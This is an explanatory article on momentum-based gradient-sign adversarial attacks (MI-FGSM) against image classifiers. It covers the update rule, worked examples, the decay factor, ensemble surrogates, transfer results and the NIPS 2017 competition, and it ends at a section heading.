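# Momentum in gradient-sign adversarial attacks and in adversarial training

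## What is a gradient-sign attack, and what problem was momentum meant to solve?

A gradient-sign attack alters an input, usually an image, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase that error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. The result is called an adversarial example. An attacker can take one such step or many. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version in which each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone, a technique from numerical optimisation called momentum. It was meant to solve the problem that attacks with many steps almost always fooled the network they were computed on but often failed against other networks.

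### Classifiers, budgets and threat models

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function $J(x, y)$ measures how far that output is from the true class $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. To decide how to change the image, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

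Without some limit, the attacker could paste in a different picture. Most work on gradient-sign attacks uses an L-infinity budget, $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means no pixel of the altered image $x^*$ may differ from the original $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$, though all of them may differ by that much at once. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and keeps $\varepsilon \le 16$ in most experiments, because people perceive a change of that size as slight noise, if at all. Other papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where a budget of 8 becomes about 0.03.

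The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot compute them. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define the black-box attacker as someone who can observe only the model's outputs. Dong and colleagues took on the harder task of attacking a model without querying it. Their attacker builds the example on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then tries it on the target model. If the example also fools the target, it has transferred. In their account, transfer is possible because different networks trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries around a given image.

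A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it predict one particular wrong class. To do this, the attacker instead computes the loss for the desired class and takes steps that lower it.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which spends the whole budget in one step:

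$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Throwing away the size of each gradient entry looks wasteful. Under an L-infinity budget it is in fact the best possible step, provided the loss is linear over the region in question. Write $g$ for the gradient and $\delta$ for the change to the image. Then

$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

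The pixels do not compete with each other, since moving one of them uses up nothing that another needs. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Take three pixels with gradient (0.5, −0.1, 0.02). The sign step gains 0.62ε. A step along the gradient itself, scaled until its largest entry meets the budget, gains only 0.52ε, because it hardly moves the second and third pixels. (Under a budget on ordinary Euclidean distance the pixels do compete, and the gradient direction is then the best one.)

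The sum also explains why such small changes do so much harm, since the gain grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on logistic regression, where FGSM is exact because the model's score is a linear function of the input. FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised their model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

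Deep networks are only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse with distance from the original image. FGSM's selling point was always speed; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that nobody meant it to find the smallest adversarial change. The obvious refinement is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM:

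$$x_0^* = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y))\right)$$

The clipping function resets any pixel outside the budget to the nearest edge of the budget, and keeps values between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps when ε = 16. Dong and colleagues instead set the step size to $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the total change cannot exceed the budget. A pixel's value can rise in one step and fall in the next if the gradient there changes sign.

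Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the attack increases the loss.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained against PGD with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units, so clipping is needed to keep the perturbation within the budget. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that PGD needs this clipping, while I-FGSM with $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ does not.

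To check how much PGD's result depended on its random starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of five images from each dataset they tested. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture is about white-box strength and doesn't address which of the end points would also fool a different network.

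### More steps, less transfer

By 2017 there was evidence that the extra steps in iterative attacks made their examples less likely to fool other networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained four networks from Google's Inception family on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attacked each network at ε = 16 and tested the resulting examples on the other three. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the network they were made on, 47–59% also fooled another, compared with 30–46% for the basic iterative method. They concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against a black box.

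Those percentages overstate the gap somewhat, because they count only the examples that fooled the surrogate. FGSM fools it on fewer images, probably the more fragile ones, which raises FGSM's transfer rate. When the same researchers counted every altered image, the target's error rate was only 1 to 10 points higher under FGSM. The difference was clearer on a stricter test, which counted an example as successful only if the true class dropped out of the network's five best guesses. On that test, 22–30% of FGSM examples succeeded, compared with 13–19% for the iterative method.

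Dong and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly to begin with. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps for I-FGSM, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |

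FGSM transferred better in 22 of the 24 combinations of surrogate and target, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) again reports better transfer from one step than from four or more.

Dong and colleagues described the dilemma by analogy with model training, treating the adversarial example as the thing being trained, the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a linear approximation across the whole budget, and where that approximation is inaccurate, the step misses even the surrogate. I-FGSM "overfits" the surrogate because it moves greedily uphill at each step and can settle on a poor local maximum, a small region where the surrogate errs but other networks do not.

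In 2017, the comparison to overfitting was still mostly an analogy. Kurakin and colleagues had offered overfitting as one possible explanation and said they had not studied it further. The transfer figures match what overfitting would produce, but they do not by themselves rule out other causes.

### Polyak's heavy ball

Momentum in optimisation goes back to Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*. Ordinary gradient descent minimises a function $f$ by stepping against its gradient. Polyak's heavy-ball method adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step, as Davenport (2021), in *Accelerated first-order methods*, sets out:

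$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha \nabla f(w_k) + \beta (w_k - w_{k-1})$$

The name comes from the physical picture of a ball with mass rolling downhill against friction. A second way of writing the method, which *Why Momentum Really Works* uses, is closer to what the attacks do:

$$z_{k+1} = \beta z_k + \nabla f(w_k), \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha z_{k+1}$$

With a constant step size, the two are the same method, since the previous step $w_k - w_{k-1}$ equals $-\alpha z_k$, where $z$ is the accumulated gradient. The latest gradient enters $z$ at full weight, the one before at weight $\beta$, the one before that at $\beta^2$, and so on. Papers on attacks usually write $\mu$ for $\beta$ and call it the decay factor.

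The standard illustration is a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Gradient descent bounces from side to side and makes slow progress along the floor. Momentum adds up the gradients, so the sideways parts, which keep changing sign, largely cancel, while the parts along the floor all point the same way and accumulate. With $\beta$ = 0.9, a constant gradient of 1 builds up towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while a gradient of size 1 that flips sign at every step settles at a size of 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53.

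So the cancellation is only partial, and most of the benefit comes from the build-up along the floor. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes this point to dispute the common description of momentum as a damper. In its example, 30 steps in a narrow bowl end at a loss of 0.3230 without momentum and 0.2785 with it. The theoretical gain can be much larger. For smooth, strongly convex functions (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), the number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature. With well-chosen settings, the number of steps the heavy-ball method needs grows with the square root of that ratio. Davenport notes that at a ratio of 100, this means about a tenth as many steps.

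None of these guarantees carries over to an attack, because the loss that the attacker maximizes is not concave, and a gradient-sign attack discards the length of the accumulated gradient, which is where the speed-up shows. I-FGSM did not need to be faster anyway, since it already fooled the surrogate nearly every time. Dong and colleagues hoped momentum would provide a steadier direction that would carry the example past local maxima peculiar to the surrogate. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps the small steps of I-FGSM but takes the sign of the accumulated gradient instead of the current one.

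### Adversarial training and the optimiser's own momentum

The same attacks are also a tool for defence. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples generated against it as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

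The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss with those changes fixed. In practice the trainer alternates between the two, running a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and then making one ordinary weight update on the altered batch. Multi-step adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs its own gradient. Single-step, or fast, adversarial training uses one FGSM-like step instead.

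Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack is specified. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that networks trained on single-step examples can learn to make their gradients uninformative, so that single-step attacks fail while the network remains vulnerable to better ones. Many later papers therefore report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and count an image as robust only if the network withstands all four. Single-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost nothing partway through training.

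Adversarial training can use momentum in the attack, in the weight optimiser, or in both, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Attack momentum accumulates gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, and changes which adversarial examples the network learns from. Optimiser momentum accumulates gradients with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, from one batch to the next, and changes how the network learns from those examples. Optimiser momentum has been standard in deep learning since well before MI-FGSM; *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013) found it crucial for training deep networks, along with carefully chosen starting weights. When a paper on adversarial training lists "momentum 0.9" among its settings, this normally refers to the optimiser.

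## How does the momentum update work, and how much did it improve transfer?

MI-FGSM differs from I-FGSM only in that each step follows the sign of the accumulated gradient instead of the latest gradient. When Dong and colleagues ran both attacks for ten steps, MI-FGSM fooled networks other than the surrogate about twice as often as I-FGSM did. Part of that advantage comes from using ten steps, because I-FGSM transfers poorly at that setting.

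### The update, line by line

The attacker chooses a budget $\varepsilon$, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$. The attack starts from the clean image, $x_0^* = x$, with an accumulated gradient of zero, $g_0 = 0$. Each step then has two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}), \qquad \alpha = \varepsilon / T$$

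In the first line, the attacker computes the gradient at the current altered image, as in I-FGSM, and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This makes the gradient's L1 norm 1 without changing its direction. The attacker then multiplies the old sum by $\mu$ and adds the normalised gradient. In the second line, the attacker moves each pixel up or down by $\alpha$, depending on the sign of its entry in the new sum.

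If $\mu = 0$, the old sum drops out and the attack is I-FGSM, while $\mu = 1$ keeps every past gradient at full weight. Dong and colleagues used $\mu = 1$ in their main tests because transfer peaked near that value.

I-FGSM doesn't need to normalise the gradient, because the gradient's sign doesn't depend on its length. MI-FGSM adds up gradients from different steps before it takes the sign, so without normalisation a long gradient would count for more than a short one. Dong and colleagues normalised because they noticed that the gradient's scale varied between steps. They used the L1 norm but wrote that any other measure of length would work.

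The cross-entropy loss is likely to make the gradient's size vary between steps. A network's last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities $p_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_j$ for a wrong class $j$ and $p_y - 1$ for the true class $y$. When the network gives the true class a probability of 99.99%, none of these derivatives is larger than 0.0001 in size. Once the attack has pushed that probability close to zero, the derivative for the true class is close to −1. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives by the network's own to get the gradient on the pixels, which can therefore grow by a factor of thousands during an attack. Without normalisation, the gradients from late steps, when the surrogate is already wrong, would far outweigh those from early steps.

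As in I-FGSM, $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ cannot move a pixel outside the budget $\varepsilon$, so the attack doesn't need to clip the perturbation. Pixel values must still be kept within the valid image range. The algorithm in the original paper omits this step, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that clips to that range.

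With this step size, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction. Each step in the wrong direction reduces its final displacement by $2\alpha$, so one such step out of ten leaves the pixel at $0.8\varepsilon$. An attack with a steadier direction therefore uses more of the budget.

Momentum barely increases the time and memory the attack needs, since it requires no extra gradients and only one extra array the size of the image. Tao and colleagues timed ten steps at 20.7 seconds with I-FGSM and 20.9 seconds with MI-FGSM.

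### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixels, $\mu = 1$ and four steps, so that $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$. Suppose that both attacks meet the same four normalised gradients:

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves by | Accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−α, +α) | (0.1, 0.9) | (+α, +α) |
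| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (+α, +α) | (0.8, 1.2) | (+α, +α) |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−α, +α) | (0.4, 1.8) | (+α, +α) |
| Total | | (0, ε) | | (ε, ε) |

The gradient on the first pixel changes sign at every step. I-FGSM takes the sign of each gradient before adding up the steps, so it ignores the gradients' sizes and moves the pixel back and forth by the same amount. After four steps, the pixel is back at its original value. MI-FGSM accumulates the gradients before taking the sign. Because the positive gradients (0.6 and 0.7) are larger in magnitude than the negative ones (-0.5 and -0.4), the accumulated gradient stays above zero, and MI-FGSM keeps raising the pixel until it reaches the edge of the budget.

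The same example shows what normalisation does. Suppose the first gradient had originally been a thousand times shorter than the other three and the attacker had not normalised. The sum on the first pixel would then be 0.0006, −0.4994, 0.2006 and −0.1994 after the four steps. Because its sign would flip at every step, MI-FGSM would also end at (0, ε).

In a real attack, the two methods would be at different images after step 2, so their gradients would no longer be the same. The example is still consistent with measurements by Dong and colleagues, who found that successive steps of MI-FGSM point in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM.

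MI-FGSM changes the first pixel as much as the second, although the evidence for changing the first is much weaker (a final sum of 0.4 against 1.8). It also makes a larger change overall, since the perturbation (ε, ε) has a Euclidean length of about 1.41ε, while (0, ε) has a length of ε. Two attacks with the same L-infinity budget therefore need not alter the image by the same amount.

### Euclidean budgets, targeted attacks and several surrogates

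Dong and colleagues extended the method to a budget on Euclidean, or L2, distance. The first line of the update stays the same. In the second, the attacker steps along the accumulated gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

With $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, the step lengths add up to $\varepsilon$, so the image again stays within the budget. This update has no sign function, so pixels with a larger accumulated gradient move further. In the worked example, the fourth step would move the second pixel 4.5 times as far as the first pixel.

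For a targeted attack, the attacker accumulates the gradient of the loss for the desired class $y^*$ and steps against it:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

(The original paper prints $J$ in place of its gradient in the numerator, which is plainly a misprint.)

The attacker can also use several surrogates at once. An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, an idea that Dong and colleagues took from earlier work. Their contribution was to average the networks' logits. If network $k$ has logits $l_k(x)$ and weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, the attacker computes

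$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x), \qquad J(x, y) = -\log\left(\mathrm{softmax}(l(x))_y\right)$$

and runs MI-FGSM on this loss as if it came from a single network.

Dong and colleagues compared averaging the networks' logits with averaging their probabilities and averaging their losses. They used each of four networks in turn as the target and the other three as surrogates, and tested FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Averaging the logits gave the highest success rate on the target in all 12 cases, 1 to 9 percentage points above the better alternative. They suggested that logits preserve more of the fine detail in each network's output.

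The gradients suggest another possible reason. When the attacker averages the losses, the gradient is

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_j (p_{k,j} - \mathbf{1}_{j=y}) \, \nabla_x l_{k,j}(x)$$

where $p_{k,j}$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $j$, and $\mathbf{1}_{j=y}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. A network that is still almost certain of the true class has values of $p_{k,j} - \mathbf{1}_{j=y}$ close to zero, so it hardly affects the gradient. The networks that the attack has already fooled dominate it. When the attacker averages the logits, one shared set of probabilities $p_j$ replaces the separate $p_{k,j}$, and the network that still resists counts along with the rest.

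### Transfer from a single surrogate

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on the same 1,000 ImageNet images as FGSM and I-FGSM, again with $\varepsilon = 16$ and ten steps. Four of their seven networks were trained normally (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152), and the other three were trained adversarially. The team used each normally trained network in turn as the surrogate and the other six networks as targets.

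When Inception v3 was the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. Both MI-FGSM and I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself every time. In one example from Dong and colleagues, Inception v3 correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence, but after ten steps of MI-FGSM it classified the altered photograph as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

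MI-FGSM had the highest transfer rate in all 24 combinations of surrogate and target, and it more than doubled I-FGSM's rate in 20 of them. On the surrogates themselves, the two attacks' success rates were never more than 0.1 points apart. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 26 points.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reran the comparison in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* and got lower success rates, but the attacks ranked in the same order. They used 5,000 images, $\varepsilon = 15$ and about 18 steps of size 1. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the success rates were 23.5% for FGSM, 14.8% for I-FGSM and 36.6% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM again beat both other attacks in all 24 combinations. In recent tests at half the original budget, Tao and colleagues report 20.6% for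 I-FGSM and 36.8% for MI-FGSM from ResNet-34 to Inception v3.

### Does the gain depend on the number of steps?

With a single step, $\alpha$ equals $\varepsilon$ and the accumulated gradient has the same sign as that step's gradient, so I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both identical to FGSM. Both therefore start at 28.2% in the test from Inception v3 to Inception v4.

Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten. I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually fell, reaching 22.8% on Inception v4. MI-FGSM's success on Inception v4 rose from 28.2% to 48.8%, though they describe it only as staying high. On the surrogate, both attacks improved from 72.3% to 100%. With momentum, attackers no longer had to choose between fooling the surrogate reliably and fooling other networks.

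The decline also means that a comparison at ten steps tests I-FGSM at a poor setting. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) measured how much this matters by making adversarial examples from 10,000 ImageNet images on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with $\varepsilon = 16$ and between 1 and 20 steps. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM transferred worse, while MI-FGSM at first transferred better. At ten steps, the average success rate was 36.1% for I-FGSM and 55.6% for MI-FGSM. With the best settings for each attack, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%. Tuning narrowed the gap from 19.5 points to 5.1, mostly by improving I-FGSM.

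That result doesn't hold for every surrogate. In the 2017 test from Inception v3 to Inception v4, I-FGSM transferred best with one step, and MI-FGSM still beat it by about 20 points. In the rerun by Xie and colleagues, MI-FGSM beat one-step FGSM by 13 points on the same pair. So momentum helps even against a well-chosen baseline, but the familiar claim that it doubles transfer depends on comparing it with ten-step I-FGSM.

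Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target. They kept the step size at 1, so the number of steps grew with the budget. Success on ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM, which can therefore reach a given success rate with a less visible change to the image. On the surrogate, FGSM became less successful at large budgets, presumably because the linear approximation fails over such a long step.

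### Adding more surrogates

Attacking several networks at once raised transfer about as much as momentum did. The next table combines two experiments by Dong and colleagues, both with $\varepsilon = 16$ and ten steps. The "best single surrogate" columns give the highest success rate against the target from attacking any one of the other three ordinary networks. The "three surrogates" columns give the success rate when the attacker averaged the logits of all three.

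| Target | I-FGSM, best single surrogate | MI-FGSM, best single surrogate | I-FGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.8% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 22.8% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.7% | 54.9% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

For the first three targets, adding momentum to one surrogate gave nearly the same result as adding two more surrogates without momentum. Momentum was clearly better only on ResNet-152. Combining the two techniques also worked well, as momentum still added between 16 points (on Inception v3) and 26 points (on ResNet-152) with three surrogates.

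Using more surrogates also reversed the usual ranking, in which FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM. With three surrogates, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%, and I-FGSM did better on the other three targets too. This fits the comparison with overfitting, because the added surrogates kept I-FGSM's extra steps from hurting transfer, much as more training data usually reduces overfitting.

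The gains were similar under an L2 budget. Dong and colleagues set it to $16\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values in the image. This is the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 16, so the L2 budget includes every perturbation in the L-infinity budget, as well as others. For attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 39.9% to 67.6%.

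Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer. Citing earlier work, Dong and colleagues assumed that targeted examples made on a single surrogate could not transfer on ImageNet, so they used six surrogates. They ran 20 steps with $\varepsilon = 48$, three times the usual budget. MI-FGSM made the four ordinary networks predict the chosen class on 11–18% of images, compared with 3–9% for I-FGSM. Neither attack reached 1% on the three adversarially trained networks.

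### Which defended networks did MI-FGSM fool?

The three adversarially trained networks came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They learned only from clean images and single-step adversarial examples, which replaced half the images in each batch. Each example lowered the loss for the class that seemed least likely. Each batch's examples came from either the network being trained or one of a few fixed networks. Training could not make the fixed networks' gradients uninformative.

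These networks resisted the transferred attacks of the time well. The Inception-ResNet v2 version misclassified 20.2% of clean images and 27.0% of images under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. FGSM was the strongest of those attacks because iterative ones seldom transferred. Iterative attacks still worked on these networks in a white-box setting, so the networks resisted black-box attacks partly because iterative attacks transferred poorly, which is the problem momentum was meant to fix.

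MI-FGSM from a single surrogate did not get far with them. Dong and colleagues report success rates of at most 26.1%, and at most 15.7% against the Inception-ResNet v2 version. They then held out one defended network at a time, used the other six networks as surrogates and took 20 steps:

| Held-out defended network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, trained with two fixed networks | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
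| Inception v3, trained with three fixed networks | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained with two fixed networks | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

The six surrogates in this test always included the other two defended networks, which helped the attacker considerably. The two Inception v3 versions share an architecture, a training method and two of the fixed networks. But similarity alone was not enough for the attack to transfer well. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had found that the first version resisted examples made on the second, and I-FGSM stays below 19% in the table with the same surrogates.

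None of the seven networks had trained on multi-step examples, so these results do not show that momentum helps against networks that have. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because against a defence that Tao and colleagues describe only as adversarial training, I-FGSM succeeded 32.1% of the time and MI-FGSM 32.9%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

MI-FGSM became well known through a competition at the 2017 NIPS (now NeurIPS) machine learning conference. Google Brain organised it, with separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. As Kurakin and colleagues describe, teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images. Attacks could not query the defences. Each attack had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images, and the organisers randomly set the perturbation budget for each batch to 4, 8,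 12 or 16. An attack's score was the fraction of its attempts that succeeded across all images and defences. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their non-targeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with $\mu = 1$ on the weighted average of eight networks' logits. Seven of the networks came from the paper, and the eighth was another adversarially trained Inception v3, with a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The entry scored 0.782, while the organisers' FGSM baseline scored 0.346.

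The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, scored 0.777 with an iterative attack on several networks that applied random transformations to the image. Huang's description of the method has no momentum term. Huang's attack fooled its most difficult defence on 34.1% of images, while the winner's fooled its own most difficult defence on 13.6%. The results show that momentum with an ensemble was among the best approaches at the time, but other techniques did almost as well without it.

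In the targeted track, the team scored 0.402, ahead of 0.369 for the runner-up and 0.200 for the best baseline. This entry did not use the targeted formula from the paper. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the accumulated gradient to whole numbers and limited these to the range from −2 to 2:

$$x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\left(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

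Pixels with a small accumulated gradient did not change, while those with a large one changed by $2\alpha$. Steps of that size could exceed the perturbation budget, but the organisers clipped every submitted image to stay within it.

The targeted score is weak evidence about transfer. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed at several widely used public networks instead, which could work because many defences contained such networks. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, most of the final submissions built on its Inception-ResNet v2 network, which was public by then, and both winning attacks included that network among their surrogates. The attacker therefore already had the gradients of the main component in many defences.

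To separate the effect of momentum from that of the ensemble, Xie and colleagues ran the winning non-targeted configuration with and without momentum against the top three defences. Momentum raised the success rate only from 14.0% to 14.9% against the winning defence. It helped more against the second-placed defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image (35.6% to 45.7%), and the third, which applies a series of image transformations (30.9% to 46.6%). They also tested three baseline networks that were among the surrogates. I-FGSM already fooled these more than 96% of the time, and momentum lowered its success by about a point or less. The average success rate across the three defences and three networks rose from 62.4% to 66.4%.

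## What does the decay factor do, and why is it usually set to 1?

The decay factor μ controls how much weight past gradients keep in the accumulated gradient. It is usually set to 1. Dong and colleagues got their best transfer near that value, and later tests of non-targeted attacks mostly gave similar results. The choice is more disputed for targeted attacks, because giving old gradients a lot of weight may keep the attack from changing direction when necessary.

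### How much each gradient counts

As in the heavy-ball method, a gradient that is $k$ steps old has weight $\mu^k$. If $n_s$ is the normalised gradient at step $s$, the accumulated gradient after $t$ steps is

$$g_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu^{t-s} n_s$$

At the tenth step the first gradient is nine steps old, and its weight depends heavily on μ:

| μ | Weight of first gradient (latest = 1) | First gradient's share of all weight | Latest gradient's share |
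|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 5.9% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 20% | 3.9% |
| 2.0 | 512 | 50% | 0.1% |

When the decay factor μ is 0, the attack is I-FGSM, which uses only the current gradient. When μ is between 0 and 1, a gradient's weight shrinks with each later iteration. When μ is above 1, the weight grows instead, so the earliest gradients dominate and the name "decay factor" no longer fits.

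Only the ratios between the weights matter, since the attacker takes the sign of the sum. Dividing every weight by $\mu^{t-1}$ leaves the signs unchanged and gives the first gradient a weight of 1, the second $1/\mu$, the third $1/\mu^2$ and so on. With μ = 2, each gradient therefore has half the weight of the one before it, while with μ = 0.5 each has half the weight of the one after it.

Suppose the gradient on some pixel has the same size at every step and only its sign varies. At μ = 0.5 or less, the latest gradient outweighs all the earlier ones together (0.5 + 0.25 + … stays below 1), so the pixel moves exactly as it would under I-FGSM. At μ = 2 or more, the first gradient outweighs all the later ones together, so the pixel keeps moving in its first direction and ends up where a single FGSM step would have put it. Real gradients vary in size, so these thresholds are only approximate,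 but raising μ still makes the attack behave less like I-FGSM and more like FGSM.

### The two-pixel example with other values

With other values of μ, the four gradients on the first pixel of the earlier example give:

| μ | Accumulated gradient after each step | Moves | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, −0.5, 0.7, −0.4 | + − + − | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, −0.2, 0.6, −0.1 | + − + − | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6, −0.02, 0.68, 0.15 | + − + + | 0.5ε |
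| 1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 | + + + + | ε |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.7, 2.1, 3.8 | + + + + | ε |

At μ = 0.5 the accumulated gradient still changes sign at every step, so momentum achieves nothing on this pixel. (The second pixel reaches the edge of the budget at any μ, because all its gradients are positive.)

The results for μ = 1 and μ = 2 look the same only because the first gradient happened to point the right way. Suppose it had been −0.6, followed by three gradients of 0.5. With μ = 0.5, the pixel would reverse direction at the second step and finish at +0.5ε. With μ = 1, it would reverse at the third step and finish back at 0. With μ = 2, the sums would be −0.6, −0.7, −0.9 and −1.3, so the pixel would finish at −ε even though three of its four gradients were positive.

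### The original test

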